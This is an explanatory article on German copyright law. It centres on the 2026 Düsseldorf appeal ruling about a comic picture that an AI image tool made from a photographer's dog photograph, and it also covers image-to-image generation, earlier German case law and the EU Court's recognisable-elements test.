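# The 2026 Düsseldorf ruling on an AI comic picture made from a dog photograph

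## The photograph, the AI picture and the dispute

On 2 April 2026 the Higher Regional Court (Oberlandesgericht) of Düsseldorf, a German appeal court, refused to stop the operator of a dog school from publishing a comic-style picture of a diving dog. He had made it by uploading a photographer's underwater photograph to an AI image tool. The judges held that his picture copied the subject of her photograph but not the creative choices that copyright protects. They also held that he had not shown that the AI picture was itself a protected work.

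Copyright lets the maker of a text, a picture or a piece of music decide who may copy and publish it. Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures or music on instruction. Many of the copyright disputes over it concern training, the stage at which a developer feeds existing material into a model. *AI and Copyright* (2026), a survey of the German rulings by the law firm Morgan Lewis, covers two prominent ones. In Hamburg, a photographer sued the nonprofit LAION, which had processed his pictures to build a training dataset. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Düsseldorf case is about output and involves one user, one uploaded photograph and one resulting picture.

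### From the cooperation to the appeal

The photographer specialises in portraits of dogs diving for toys, which she sells. The photograph at issue shows a dog under water reaching for a red toy, which Morgan Lewis describes as a ball. She had elaborately edited the photograph, according to heise online's *AI images in copyright law*.

Her opponent had once worked with her. Neither heise online nor the fullest account, Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo*, reports what the two had agreed about the use of her pictures. Fstoppers advises photographers to watch who has access to their files, because a former partner holding the originals "is exactly how this case started". PhotoWorkout (2026), a photography blog, says the upload happened after the two had stopped working together. The other reports call him a former partner, which is consistent with that order but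 doesn't prove it.

He uploaded one of her photographs, prompted the software to generate a new image and put the result on his website. Her photograph is a close-up that shows little beyond the dog's head and the toy. His picture shows the whole dog in a flat cartoon style, with exaggerated paws.

She began with a warning letter (Abmahnung), the usual first step in a German copyright dispute. In such a letter, the claimant describes the alleged infringement and demands that the recipient stop, normally by signing a promise to pay a penalty if he does it again. A claimant who skips this step may have to pay the costs if the other side gives in as soon as the case reaches court. The letter had no effect, so she applied to the Regional Court (Landgericht) of Düsseldorf for an interim injunction.

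An interim injunction is a fast, provisional order to stop an act, which a court can issue before and separately from a full trial. An applicant must make it credible, for instance with sworn statements, that she has the right she asserts and that the matter is urgent, which is a lower standard than ordinary proof. Morgan Lewis describes the order the applicant wanted in the Düsseldorf case as a ban on reproducing the AI picture, while heise online describes it as a ban on distributing the picture.

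The Regional Court ruled against her. It considered the AI picture a free adaptation, meaning a new work different enough from the one it used that its maker needs no consent. She appealed, and the appeal judges rejected the free-adaptation argument but ruled against her on other grounds.

Fstoppers, heise online and Morgan Lewis date only the last of these steps. The file number, I-20 W 2/26, gives a rough idea of when the step before it, her appeal, took place. The "20" stands for the 20th Civil Senate, the "W" for complaints against lower courts' orders in civil matters, and "2/26" for the second such complaint that this panel registered in 2026. Her appeal therefore probably arrived in the first weeks of the year. The Regional Court's refusal is unlikely to be much older, since the law allows only two weeks for a complaint of this type. It remains unclear when he made the picture and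 how long it had been online before she wrote to him.

### The two courts

Civil cases in Germany start in a Local Court (Amtsgericht) or a Regional Court, depending mainly on the sum at stake. Appeals from the Regional Courts go to one of 24 Higher Regional Courts, and the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) in Karlsruhe is above those. AI disputes have reached every level. Morgan Lewis's survey includes a Munich Local Court ruling of February 2026 on three AI-generated logos, while the LAION case went from the Hamburg Regional Court to the Hamburg Higher Regional Court and then to the Federal Court of Justice.

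The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court is one level below the Federal Court of Justice. Its rulings carry weight with the lower courts in its district, but the higher regional courts in Hamburg, Munich or Cologne are free to disagree. The Federal Court of Justice can settle such disagreements in ordinary lawsuits, but it does not hear appeals in interim proceedings, so the photographer could not appeal this order there.

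The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the EU directives on which much of German copyright law is now based. German judges have to follow its interpretations, although it is outside the German court hierarchy and hears no appeals from German courts. In this case, its interpretations mattered more than anything the Federal Court of Justice had said.

### Two rights in one photograph

The German Copyright Act (Urheberrechtsgesetz) protects *works*, which section 2(2) limits to "personal intellectual creations". German courts read "personal" as human. Under the EU standard, as Morgan Lewis summarises it, a work must be original and express its author's own intellectual creation. Protection begins when the author makes the work, without registration, and ends seventy years after the author's death.

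Nearly all photographs qualify as photographic works, even though the camera does so much on its own. Lecture notes from the University of Greifswald (2026) trace the modern approach, which requires some individuality but no special degree of creative design, to a 1993 EU directive on the length of copyright. In a 2011 case about portraits of the Austrian kidnap victim Natascha Kampusch as a child, the EU Court of Justice explained how a photographer can show individuality. The photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting beforehand, then the framing, angle and atmosphere, and later the way of developing the picture or the editing software.

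The protection covers only those choices. *AI output and copyright infringement*, a summary by the law firm D Young & Co, reports that the Düsseldorf judges looked at the perspective, framing, sharpness and lighting of the diving dog photograph. Copyright does not protect the motif, meaning the subject or scene that a picture shows, so anyone may put a dog in a pool with a red toy and photograph it from below.

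German law also has a second right, which many countries lack. Section 72 of the Act protects the *simple photograph*, which need not be original or involve any creative choice. Purely technical reproductions, such as photocopies and scans, do not count. The right generally lasts fifty years from publication. According to the Greifswald notes, its content largely matches that of an author's copyright, so courts often don't decide which kind of photograph a case involves.

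Photographic works and simple photographs overlap almost completely. Even a holiday snapshot, once lawyers' standard example of a simple photograph, can be a work under the EU Court's approach, because the person taking it chooses a frame and an angle. On the prevailing German view, every photographic work is also a simple photograph, so the Düsseldorf photographer could have both rights in the same file. Copyright in the photographic work covers her creative choices, while the section 72 right covers the photograph as a recorded image, however creative it is. In most disputes the difference doesn't matter, because someone who copies a whole photograph takes both the creative choices and the recorded image. It may matter when a machine processes the whole file and produces something that looks quite different.

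Either right lets its owner forbid certain uses, and three of them bear on this case:

- *Copying* (section 16). This covers any fixation, on paper or on a server, permanent or temporary.
- *Making available online* (section 19a). Putting a picture on a public website is enough, whether or not anyone visits the page.
- *Publishing or exploiting an adaptation* (section 23). As a rule, people may rework someone else's picture at home for themselves. They need consent once they publish the result.

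In December 2025, the Munich appeal court decided a dispute between a painter of advertising posters and the administrator of an artist's estate. It held that the copying right covers reworked versions that keep the character of the original, as well as exact duplicates (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). A comic version of a photograph can therefore infringe the right even if no pixels match.

The second sentence of section 23(1) sets the limit. A newly created work that keeps sufficient distance from the work it used is not an adaptation under the Act, and its maker may publish it without asking permission. The Regional Court considered the dog school operator's picture a free adaptation of this kind. The appeal judges disagreed, because the sentence applies only to a newly created *work*, and a picture that does not itself qualify as a work cannot benefit from it.

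### How image-to-image generation works

heise online describes what the dog school operator did as an "image-to-image" process. The term means that the user supplies a picture, usually together with a prompt (the written instruction), and that the model computes a new picture from both.

The classic version uses a diffusion model. To train one, developers take very large numbers of pictures, add random noise to them in varying amounts and adjust a neural network until it can estimate the noise in each. The trained network can then run the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, removes a little of what it estimates to be noise, and repeats this some dozens of times until a clean picture remains, one that never existed before. Image-to-image generation changes only the starting point, so that the process begins from a noisy version of the user's upload. In Stable Diffusion, an openly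 available model released in August 2022, it goes like this:

1. An encoder compresses the upload. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, about one forty-eighth as many numbers as before. The grid keeps shapes, colours and rough textures in a coded form.
2. The program mixes random noise into the grid. Written as a formula, $z = a\,z_0 + b\,\varepsilon$, where $z_0$ is the encoded upload, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and the two weights satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. More noise thus means less picture.
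3. The network removes the noise step by step under guidance of the prompt. At each step it makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt ("comic drawing of a dog under water", say) and one without. The program takes the difference between them and exaggerates it, typically by a factor of about seven, which pushes the result towards pictures that fit the words.
4. A decoder turns the cleaned grid back into pixels.

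The amount of noise in the second step depends on a setting that most programs of this type call *strength*, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the upload comes back practically unchanged, while at 1 almost nothing of it is left and the picture comes almost entirely from the prompt. The noise does not increase linearly with strength. With Stable Diffusion's original noise schedule, a strength of 0.3 gives the upload a weight $a$ of about 0.8 and the noise a weight $b$ of about 0.6. At 0.75, the default in the image-to-image script that came with the model, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.97.

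Even a quarter can be enough to preserve a composition. Noise first destroys fine detail, such as fur, bubbles and the exact edge of an ear. Large shapes survive much more noise because random noise tends to cancel out over a wide area, so a big dark patch on the left is still detectably darker than its surroundings. The network builds its new picture around whatever it can still detect. At middling settings, the result typically keeps the old layout but has new surface detail, which is why the technique became popular for turning photographs into drawings.

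The method goes back to *SDEdit*, a 2021 paper by Chenlin Meng and colleagues. Without using text prompts, they added noise to crude coloured brushstrokes or rough collages and had a diffusion model turn them into realistic pictures with the same arrangement. Adding more noise, which is what the strength setting controls, made the results more realistic but less faithful to the input. They found a workable compromise somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 of the full range.

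This is awkward for photographers and for anyone who restyles their pictures, because composition survives longest in the noise, and copyright protects a photograph's framing and perspective, among other things. A low-strength comic version of the diving dog would most likely have shown a head of the same size in the same place, with the body receding behind it as in the original. The picture on the dog school's website shows a whole dog, which suggests a high strength setting on a tool of this type, or perhaps many attempts.

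He may well have used a different type of tool. By 2025 several widely used systems no longer started from a noisy copy of the upload. FLUX.1 Kontext, from the German company Black Forest Labs, starts from pure noise and uses the encoded upload as a reference at every step. The image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in March 2025 takes the uploaded picture as part of its input and produces a new one piece by piece, much as a language model continues a text. Tools like these generally offer no strength setting. How much of the original remains depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's training, and a user who types "make this a comic" has little control over whether the framing stays the same.

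None of this can be checked against the actual picture. Fstoppers mentions only "AI software", and neither heise online nor Morgan Lewis names a product. The prompts are also unknown. According to heise online, the court had directed the dog school operator to explain which instructions he had given and what creative decisions he had made, and he could not or would not do so. The judges therefore had to compare the two pictures without his account of how he had made one from the other.

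## How German courts judged imitated pictures before December 2025

German judges had compared originals with imitations for decades before image generators existed. For most of that time, they applied section 24 of the Copyright Act, which allowed the "free use" of other people's works. Parliament repealed section 24 in 2021 but kept much of the idea in the free-adaptation rule, which the Regional Court applied to the dog school operator's picture.

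### Fading and inner distance

Under section 24(1), anyone who had created an independent work in free use of someone else's could publish and sell it without the author's permission. The rule was older than the Act, and the Federal Court of Justice noted in *Porsche 911* (2022), a judgment about car design, that the copyright statutes of the early twentieth century already contained it. It existed because painters, composers and writers build on what others have made and need some room to do so.

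The Act did not define free use, so the courts had to. They looked at the distance between the new work and the individual features it had borrowed. The use was free if those features "faded" (verblassten) beside the character of the new work, so that the older work seemed no more than a stimulus. Whether they faded depended on how distinctive each work was, so a very distinctive original could show through a great deal of new material.

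Parody did not fit the formula, because a parody fails if the audience can't recognise its target. For such cases the courts accepted an "inner distance" (innerer Abstand). The borrowed features could remain visible as long as the new work was clearly set apart by how it treated them, usually through mockery or criticism. In 2003, the Federal Court of Justice allowed a magazine's caricature of the German parliament's eagle on this ground, even though readers could easily recognise the original.

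The Federal Court of Justice returned to parody in 2016, in a case about a photograph of an actress. Someone had edited it to make her look fat for an online competition, and a newspaper's website had shown the result. By then the EU Court of Justice had defined parody for the whole Union as something that evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it and expresses humour or mockery. A parody need not be an original creation. The German court interpreted section 24 using this definition.

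From then on section 24 had two separate functions. It was Germany's parody exception, and it also set the outer limit of an author's rights over works that resembled her own. Only the second function matters for the diving dog picture. Its flat cartoon style and exaggerated paws may be funny, but nobody has described it as making fun of the photograph.

### How a two-second sample ended section 24

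The case that led to the end of section 24 was about music. In 1997 the producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas took about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the band Kraftwerk, and looped it under "Nur mir", a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. Two members of the band, Ralf Hütter and Florian Schneider-Esleben, sued. The litigation had lasted about twenty years when the EU Court of Justice ruled, according to *The CJEU Pelham decision* (2019).

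The two musicians relied on the right of a phonogram producer, which protects a recording whether or not it is creative. German courts had extended section 24's free-use rule to recordings by analogy. According to *The Pelham Chronicles*, however, samplers could not invoke the rule if an average producer could have recreated the sequence with his own means. The Federal Constitutional Court then suggested that the Federal Court of Justice ask the EU judges how section 24 fitted with EU law.

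The EU Court of Justice ruled on 29 July 2019 that a phonogram producer can object even to a very short sample, unless the sampler has altered it so much that listeners no longer recognise it. It also held that member states may not add exceptions to those in Article 5 of the EU copyright directive of 2001. The directive covers caricature, parody and pastiche, among other uses, but has no general exception for creating something new out of something old. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Sample, sample in my song, can they tell where you are from* (2019) identifies the open wording of section 24 as the problem. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges thought the directive already struck a fair balance between right holders and users, which left no room for an additional German limitation.

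That could have ended free use in Germany, but it survived because an exception to a right is different from the limit of the right itself. An exception permits something the right would otherwise forbid, while a use beyond the right's limit needs no exception. The EU Court of Justice had ruled out exceptions that member states create themselves, but its remark about unrecognisable samples confirmed that the rights have limits.

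The German Parliament used this distinction when it repealed section 24, effective 7 June 2021. It moved parody to a new section 51a, together with caricature and pastiche, and moved the limit to the second sentence of section 23(1), the rule about sufficient distance.

The government presented the second sentence as a continuation of the old law. According to its explanatory memorandum, which the Federal Court of Justice later quoted at length, a new work keeps sufficient distance if the borrowed features have faded so far that the older work is recognisable only in rudiments or not at all. In support, the government also cited *Infopaq*, a 2009 ruling of the EU Court of Justice, under which taking a fragment of a work infringes only if the fragment itself expresses the author's intellectual creation.

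The Hamburg appeal court found Pelham and his co-producer liable for recordings made or delivered between 22 December 2002 and 7 June 2021, but dismissed the claims for the period after the reform, according to the Bundesgerichtshof (2023). The remaining dispute was about the new pastiche exception.

### The Porsche 911 method

In April 2022 the Federal Court of Justice explained how judges should apply the new section 23, in a case about the Porsche 911. Erwin Komenda had run Porsche's body design department and died in 1966. His daughter argued that the 911 models sold since 2011, known internally as the 991 series, still used his designs. She wanted 0.25 percent of the turnover from 2014 onwards, up to five million euros. German law gives authors such a claim when their pay is far out of proportion to what the work later earns, but only for uses that fall within their copyright. The court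 therefore had to decide whether the modern 911 legally counted as a version of the Porsche 356, which Komenda had designed after the war.

It set out a sequence of steps:

1. Judges identify the objective features that make the older work creative.
2. They compare the two designs to see which of these features the newer one has taken over, and to what extent.
3. They compare the overall impression of each design, considering all the borrowed creative features together.

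If the overall impressions match, the newer design is a copy, or an adaptation if its maker has changed the older design substantially. If they differ, it is neither, and its maker needs no consent. The judges then don't have to decide whether the newer design is itself a work, which matters only when someone relies on the free-adaptation rule.

The 356 was protected for its body of flat and curved surfaces without hard edges and for its front, which had no radiator grille, a divided windscreen, and round, slightly tilted headlights set into raised wings on either side of a rounded bonnet. The 991 still had the headlights in the wings, the flowing lines and the sloping tail, but the Stuttgart appeal court had listed numerous differences and considered them far more dominant. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that assessment, so Komenda's daughter lost her claim based on the 356. It sent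 the case back to Stuttgart to reconsider whether her father had also designed the first 911.

*Porsche 911* (2023) kept "fading" as part of the law but narrowed its meaning to "a lack of recognisability of the creative elements giving rise to protection", in the English translation of the court's official headnotes. Under the old formula, the brilliance of a new work counted in its favour because it could make the borrowed parts look faint by comparison. Creating something new is no longer an excuse in itself, and even a brilliant painting infringes if the creative features of its source remain recognisable in it.

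The judgment is less clear about what happens when some features are recognisable but the whole looks different. Komenda's daughter complained that the Stuttgart judges had concentrated on the differences instead of the similarities. The Federal Court of Justice replied that they had considered both. On one reading, the result follows from the narrow protection given to the 356. Car bodies of its time had much in common, so the Stuttgart court had found creativity only in the combination of its details and had protected only that combination and marginal variations. Copying the headlights and the tail would therefore not copy the protected combination. On another reading, enough differences can outweigh a recognisable borrowing. That is hard to reconcile with the recognisable elements test of December 2025, under which the EU Court of Justice asks whether creative elements of the protected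 work recognisably reappear in the later one.

The three-step Porsche method applies to works. For sound recordings, the Federal Court of Justice explained that it is enough for a listener to recognise the sampled piece, because the producer's right rewards organisational, technical and financial effort, which goes into even the smallest part of a recording. Like the producer's right, the section 72 right in a simple photograph does not depend on creativity, so the Porsche method does not automatically apply to it.

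### What the photographer owns and what stays free

The first Porsche step, finding the creative features, is harder with a photograph than with a car. Porsche's designers chose every curve, but much of what a photograph shows was there before the photographer arrived. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Painer*, its 2011 judgment on the Kampusch portraits.

Eva-Maria Painer, a freelance photographer who worked in nurseries, had taken the portraits before Natascha Kampusch was abducted in 1998. When Kampusch escaped in 2006, the press had no recent picture of her. Several newspapers and magazines printed the old portraits, and some also printed a computer-generated likeness based on one of them to suggest what she might look like by then. Painer sued. The Austrian court asked whether a portrait photograph deserves weaker protection than other works because it leaves the photographer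 little freedom.

The EU judges held that a portrait photograph is a work if the photographer gives it a "personal touch" through her choices, such as lighting, framing and editing. They also held that the protection of such a portrait is no weaker than that of any other work, including other photographs.

The court held that a portrait can be protected if the photographer had some freedom in making it. The objection had been that nursery portraits may leave little freedom, because parents expect a sharp, friendly, well-lit picture and the photographer has to meet that expectation to sell it. The court's standard makes protection easy to obtain, but the protection does not extend to things the photographer did not choose, such as the face of the child in Painer's portrait.

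A photograph's motif remains free for others to use. If the first person to photograph a bridge at dusk could stop everyone else from doing so, she would own a view she did not make. The line between motif and creative choice is harder to draw when the photographer has staged the scene, because the pose and arrangement are then both part of what the picture shows and among her creative choices. The Federal Court of Justice had recognised this in its 2003 *Hundertwasser-Haus* judgment, when it said that a person can copy a photograph without touching the original file or print, by setting up the same scene and photographing it again.

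In that case, the imitation did not infringe rights in the photograph. The artist Friedensreich Hundertwasser sold a postcard of the Vienna apartment house that bears his name, photographed from an upstairs flat across the street. The defendant sold a framed print that showed the house from the same perspective. The judges held that common features such as a wide-angle lens did not mean the print had copied creative elements of the postcard photograph. The print still infringed copyright in the building, because Germany's exception for street views covers only what people can see from the street.

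### A cathedral, a nude and two footballers

Three years later a photographer won a case about a re-shot view. In 1990 he had photographed Freiburg Minster with a footbridge, the Karlssteg, in the foreground. The picture appeared on a postcard and in a book about the city. Another photographer took the same view for a bank's 2003 calendar, which used her picture on the cover, the March page and the back. The local court in Freiburg at first dismissed his claim. The court considered his photograph not to be a photographic work, because he had found the bridge and the minster there rather than arranging them.

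The Regional Court in Mannheim reversed that decision in *Unzulässiges Nachstellen einer Fotografie (Freiburger Münster)* (2006). It agreed that the motif already existed, and looked for creativity in how the photographer had captured it. He had shot against the light, which reduced the towers, the far end of the bridge and the people on it to silhouettes in front of an evening sky. His position and choice of focal length made the bridge narrow into a diagonal. Its surface reflected the evening light and contrasted with the still, dark shapes behind it.

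The calendar picture had a more strongly coloured sky than the older photograph, the people on its bridge were clearly a couple, and the court's expert found it more romantic. But it had the same backlight, silhouettes, diagonal and shining bridge. The court wrote that it would remind viewers of the older photograph rather than make their memory of it fade. The calendar picture was therefore an adaptation, and its maker had needed consent.

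She might still have avoided liability by showing that she had arrived at the same picture independently, since copyright does not forbid coincidental similarity. But German courts consider extensive coincidences so unlikely that they treat close similarity as initial evidence of copying. The Landgericht Mannheim added that the older picture was sold on postcards, that both photographers worked in the same area and that professionals normally know their colleagues' work. The Düsseldorf case required no such inference, because the dog school operator had uploaded the photograph.

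The photographer obtained a ban, information about the calendar and damages of 2,042.40 euros, though he had asked for 3,000. The court based the sum on a trade association's fee recommendations: 1,110 euros for the cover, 370 for the March page and 222 for the back, plus a fifth for the quality and reputation of his work.

The Freiburg pictures were both photographs, so a choice of light or lens in one had a direct counterpart in the other. When someone paints from a photograph, fewer of the choices carry over. In 1995 the Hamburg appeal court ruled against the photographer Helmut Newton in his dispute with the painter George Pusenkoff, who had used one of Newton's nudes for a painting called *Power of Blue*. The court considered the painting a free use. A change of medium is not always enough, however, because section 23 covers transformations of every kind. A painter who reproduces a photograph's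 framing, angle and lighting has carried over the choices that *Painer* lists.

Painting from a photograph can involve a good deal of creativity. In the early 1990s the artist Martin Kippenberger paid a poster painter 1,000 marks to transfer a photograph of a Berlin restaurant, the Paris Bar, onto a canvas nearly four metres wide. The picture sold at auction in 2009 for almost 2.3 million pounds, under Kippenberger's name alone. The painter sued to be named as co-author, and in 2023 the Munich Regional Court ruled in his favour. It found that he had made individual decisions about brushwork, light and shade, and the amount of detail, although the motif, size and style came from Kippenberger. Nobody had claimed that the painting infringed the photograph, but the case shows how much room a person copying a photograph by hand has to depart from it.

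No German judgment from these years dealt with a photograph turned into a comic by software. The closest in style is *Keine Urheberrechtsverletzung durch die Darstellung zweier Fußballer als Comic-Figuren* (2021), in which the Munich appeal court (OLG München) decided a dispute between two sides that had drawn the same two footballers as comic figures, under the slogan "The real Badman & Robben". The judges found that the later drawings used none of the features that made the earlier ones protectable. At most they took up the underlying idea, and they carried it out in a completely different way. The slogan was not protected either. The outcome again depended on the distinction between an idea, which anyone may use, and the particular form someone has given it.

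Artists won when someone had copied more than the idea. In August 2024 the Regional Court of Düsseldorf, which later rejected the dog photographer's application, awarded damages to a painter whose rival had based pictures on the motifs of "Burgundy Nights", "Horizon" and "Life Below Water". The painter had sued for 26,000 euros, according to the court's press release, *Urteil im Schadensersatzprozess wegen kopierter Kunstwerke* (2024).

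The Munich appeal court (OLG München) still applied the overall impression test two weeks after the EU Court of Justice had published a different test for copying. When it upheld the ruling on the Paris Bar paintings on 18 December 2025, it treated an altered version as a copy only if the overall impressions matched.

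## The EU judgment of December 2025 and its test for copying

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU, 2025) set out the new test on 4 December 2025 in a judgment about a dining table and a shelving system. The judgment covers two joined cases, one from Sweden and one from Germany, and is usually called *Mio/konektra* after the two retailers that the furniture makers had sued.

### A table and a shelf

The Swedish firm Galleri Mikael & Thomas Asplund makes dining tables under the name Palais Royal. Mio, a Swedish furniture retailer, sold a similar table in a range called Cord. Asplund sued in October 2021 and won in the first court. Mio argued that the Palais Royal tables were simple variations on designs already in the EU's design register, so copyright did not protect them. It also argued that any protection was so narrow that the differences between the tables were enough to avoid infringement.

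The German case concerned USM Haller, a Swiss furniture system of chrome-plated tubes, ball-shaped connectors and coloured metal panels. The online shop konektra sold matching spare parts, and USM did not object until konektra redesigned its shop in 2017. From 2018 the shop listed every component needed for a complete piece of furniture, advertised with pictures of finished pieces and offered to assemble the furniture at the customer's home. USM considered this a copy of its whole system.

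The two Düsseldorf courts that later dealt with the dog picture had disagreed about the shelves. The Regional Court ruled for USM, mainly on copyright grounds. The appeal court rejected the copyright claims because it did not consider the shelving system a work. Both sides appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which sent questions to the EU Court of Justice in December 2023.

The German judges asked only about what makes something a work: whether useful objects must meet a higher standard because design law already protects them, whether a designer has to make creative choices consciously, and whether later recognition counts, such as a place in a museum. The Swedish appeal court asked similar questions, but it also asked about copying. It wanted to know whether infringement depends on the older work being recognisable in the later object or on both giving the same overall impression,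 and how much it matters that the older work was only slightly creative or that other people had made similar things. These questions about copying led to the answer that cast doubt on the German overall impression test.

According to the CJEU's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), the answers bind every national court that faces a similar issue. Neither case involved a photograph, but the answer on copying interprets Articles 2 to 4 of the 2001 copyright directive, which apply to authors of every kind. Its wording is not limited to furniture.

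### Choices that show in the object

On the German court's first question, the EU judges held that useful objects must meet the same standard of originality as other works. Design law and copyright protect different things. A registered design must be new and differ in its overall impression from earlier designs, and it is protected for at most 25 years. Copyright lasts much longer and requires free and creative choices that reflect the author's personality.

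The judges require free and creative choices that give the object a unique appearance and reflect the author's personality. A choice is not free if technical, ergonomic or safety requirements dictated it, and even a free choice may not be creative. For example, a designer may be able to make a table 74 or 75 centimetres high, but neither height reflects the designer's personality.

Courts may not presume this creativity just because the designer had alternatives. They have to identify the creative choices in the shape of the object. The Swedish court had said that if every unconstrained decision counted, originality would depend on evidence of how the designer worked, and even very plain objects might get copyright protection.

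The EU judges treated a designer's intentions as ideas, which copyright does not protect until they are visible in the object. A court may consider how the designer worked, as long as the result is visible, but may not base its decision mainly on the process. A design made of familiar shapes can still be protected, because their arrangement can be original. A striking visual effect or a museum exhibition does not prove originality. A photographer therefore has to point to the light or framing in the picture, regardless of how many hours she spent in the water to take it.

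### Recognisable elements

The test for copying starts from the same creative choices. A court must establish that the defendant used creative elements of the work without consent, and then that these elements are recognisable in the later object. As in *Infopaq*, the 2009 ruling on eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles, one small part can be enough if it is itself creative.

The judges took the word "recognisable" from *Pelham*, the case about the two-second Kraftwerk sample. Eleonora Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, describes it as a safeguard added to the *Infopaq* test. This safeguard rarely matters when someone imitates a design by hand, since a creative element that nobody can recognise has hardly been copied. It matters more when a machine has processed the whole original and the result shows little of it.

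The judges rejected the overall impression test in two slightly different wordings. In their reasoning, they wrote that comparing overall impressions "cannot be decisive", because this criterion belongs to design law. In the formal answer at the end, they called the overall impression irrelevant. Read literally, only the first wording would allow a court to treat it as one sign among several. The difference is small in practice, because a judge has to look at both objects anyway to see whether an element reappears. But she can no longer dismiss a claim because the objects look different as a whole, which had been enough under the *Porsche 911* method, or ban an object merely because it looks similar.

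The degree of creative freedom does not affect the scope of protection either, as the court had already held for portraits in *Painer*. This defeats Mio's fallback argument that a simple table deserves only narrow protection. German courts had often reasoned similarly to Mio about everyday objects. They can still reach many of the same results, because a plain object usually contains few creative elements, and a competitor who avoids them does not infringe. But if he takes one of them, he cannot argue in his defence that the original was only slightly creative.

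Independent creation remains a defence, and the EU judges accepted that it can happen with useful objects because technical constraints leave fewer options. A court must determine whether it happened in the case before it. The claim does not fail merely because someone else could probably have had the same idea, although the existence of similar objects can suggest that the older one was not very original.

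The judges also said that if a table is based on an earlier design, copyright covers only what its designer added, so another table based on the same design infringes only if it copies those additions. Designers may follow the same trend or artistic movement as long as they do not copy identifiable creative elements from each other's work.

The judges did not say who has to recognise the elements, and Rosati expects "endless chaos" as a result. She points out that an interior designer, a layperson and an AI model trained on hundreds of thousands of furniture designs would recognise very different things. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art*, a blog commentary on the judgment, raises the same problem. It also criticises the court for transferring an idea from the record producer's right, which requires no originality, to authors' works in a single paragraph,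 without explaining why it fits.

The lack of a specified observer is the more practical of these problems, because the choice of observer can decide cases. An experienced photographer may recognise a lens or a lighting set-up that most viewers would not notice. In 2020, the Federal Court of Justice chose the average music listener as the observer for sound recordings. German courts could choose an average viewer for pictures, but the EU judgment does not require this.

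### Two lamps

An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. A designer makes a small table lamp with a white conical shade, a round foot and a brass stem tied into a loose knot. Conical shades and round feet are common in lamps, so a court finds her creativity only in the knot.

A competitor brings out a black floor lamp, two metres tall, with a square paper shade and three wooden legs. Her brass knot is halfway up, where the legs meet. The competitor would probably win under the overall impression test, because nobody would mistake one lamp for the other. But he loses under the recognisable elements test, because the knot, the one thing that made her lamp a work, is plainly visible in his.

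If he instead makes a table lamp with the same white cone, the same round foot and a brass stem of the same height, but leaves the stem straight, the two lamps will look almost alike from across a room. A court that relied on overall impression might ban his. Under the recognisable elements test he may sell it, because he has copied only shapes that her copyright does not cover.

The straight-stemmed lamp should have been safe in Germany even before December 2025, because a careful court following the *Porsche 911* method would have ignored the cone and the foot. However, a general resemblance might still have swayed the judges. For the black floor lamp, the law itself may have changed, because differences elsewhere in the design can no longer make up for a recognisable borrowing.

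Few real objects are as simple as this lamp. If the stem were also ordinary, and the designer's contribution was how she combined it with the shade and the foot, a competitor who copied only the stem would have copied nothing creative. A court would then have to look at the combination again.

### The Stratocaster judgment

The Regional Court of Düsseldorf considered such a combination on 22 December 2025, eighteen days after the EU judgment. *The Fender Stratocaster Before The Regional Court Of Düsseldorf* (2026), a commentary by the German law firm Bardehle Pagenberg, describes the decision as the first known in Germany to apply the new test to a work of applied art, meaning a useful object with a creative design.

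In the case, reported as Landgericht Düsseldorf (2025), the guitar maker Fender sued Yiwu Philharmonic Musical Instruments, a Chinese company which sold copies of the Stratocaster on the shopping platform AliExpress. Leo Fender had designed the Stratocaster, an electric guitar, in 1954. Fender ordered a copy as a test in April 2025, and it arrived in Meerbusch, near Düsseldorf, at the end of May. The company claimed copyright only in the guitar's body. Under an 1892 treaty between the German Empire and the United States, German law alone determines how long such a design is protected in Germany. The judges calculated that protection would last until at least 2041, fifty years after Leo Fender's death.

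The judges then looked for the designer's creative choices in the shape, as the EU judgment requires. The body has no hard edges, and its soft curves reminded them of a woman's torso. The curves on the two sides do not run parallel, and the left horn stretches further than the right, like an arm reaching for something. Together, these features reminded the judges of a dancer leaning to one side. The pickguard, the plate fixed to the front of the body, repeats the curves slightly offset. According to Fender, nothing like this had existed in 1954 apart from hints in Leo Fender's own earlier instruments.

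The Chinese guitar had the same outline, measurements and cable socket, and the same pickguard in the same place. It lacked the Fender label, but the judges considered that irrelevant, along with any difference in colour.

The judges expected that German courts would have to give up the term "overall impression". They added that creative choices often lie in a combination of elements, so looking at those elements together would probably remain important. This fits the EU judgment, under which an arrangement of familiar shapes can be original. But if courts again count non-creative features when they assess the combination, they will in effect be applying the old test. A competitor who takes half of the protected combination may also escape liability if courts define it very narrowly, much as happened with the modern Porsche.

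The Stratocaster case could not show how courts will handle that problem because, as Bardehle Pagenberg notes, the guitar was a near-identical copy and both tests gave the same result. The commentary leaves open what will happen when someone takes only individual creative elements and the rest looks different.

The decision was also a default judgment. The Chinese company never responded, so the judges had to accept Fender's account of the facts and decide only whether it justified the claim in law. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright protection for electric guitars*, another blog commentary, doubts that Fender would have won against a well-prepared opponent. The body's contours and cutaways make the guitar more comfortable to play, and the pickguard covers the electronics. A court that heard such evidence might have found fewer free choices and might not have seen a dancer in the design. The commentary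 discloses that Nordemann, one of its two authors, has since been asked to represent companies against Fender, though that doesn't affect the technical argument.

Fender nevertheless announced that the judgment gave it enforceable rights against any guitar with the Stratocaster body shape sold anywhere in the EU, but the order covers only Germany and binds only the Chinese company. SKW Schwarz's *Cease-and-Desist Tsunami in the Guitar Industry* (2026), published by a law firm that represents the guitar brand Maybach against Fender, reports that Fender has sent warning letters to numerous manufacturers and dealers based on the judgment. In a contested case, a court could still find that the Stratocaster's body is not a work. That finding would not undermine the Düsseldorf judges' reading of the EU test, which was a question of law and did not depend on Fender's version of the facts.

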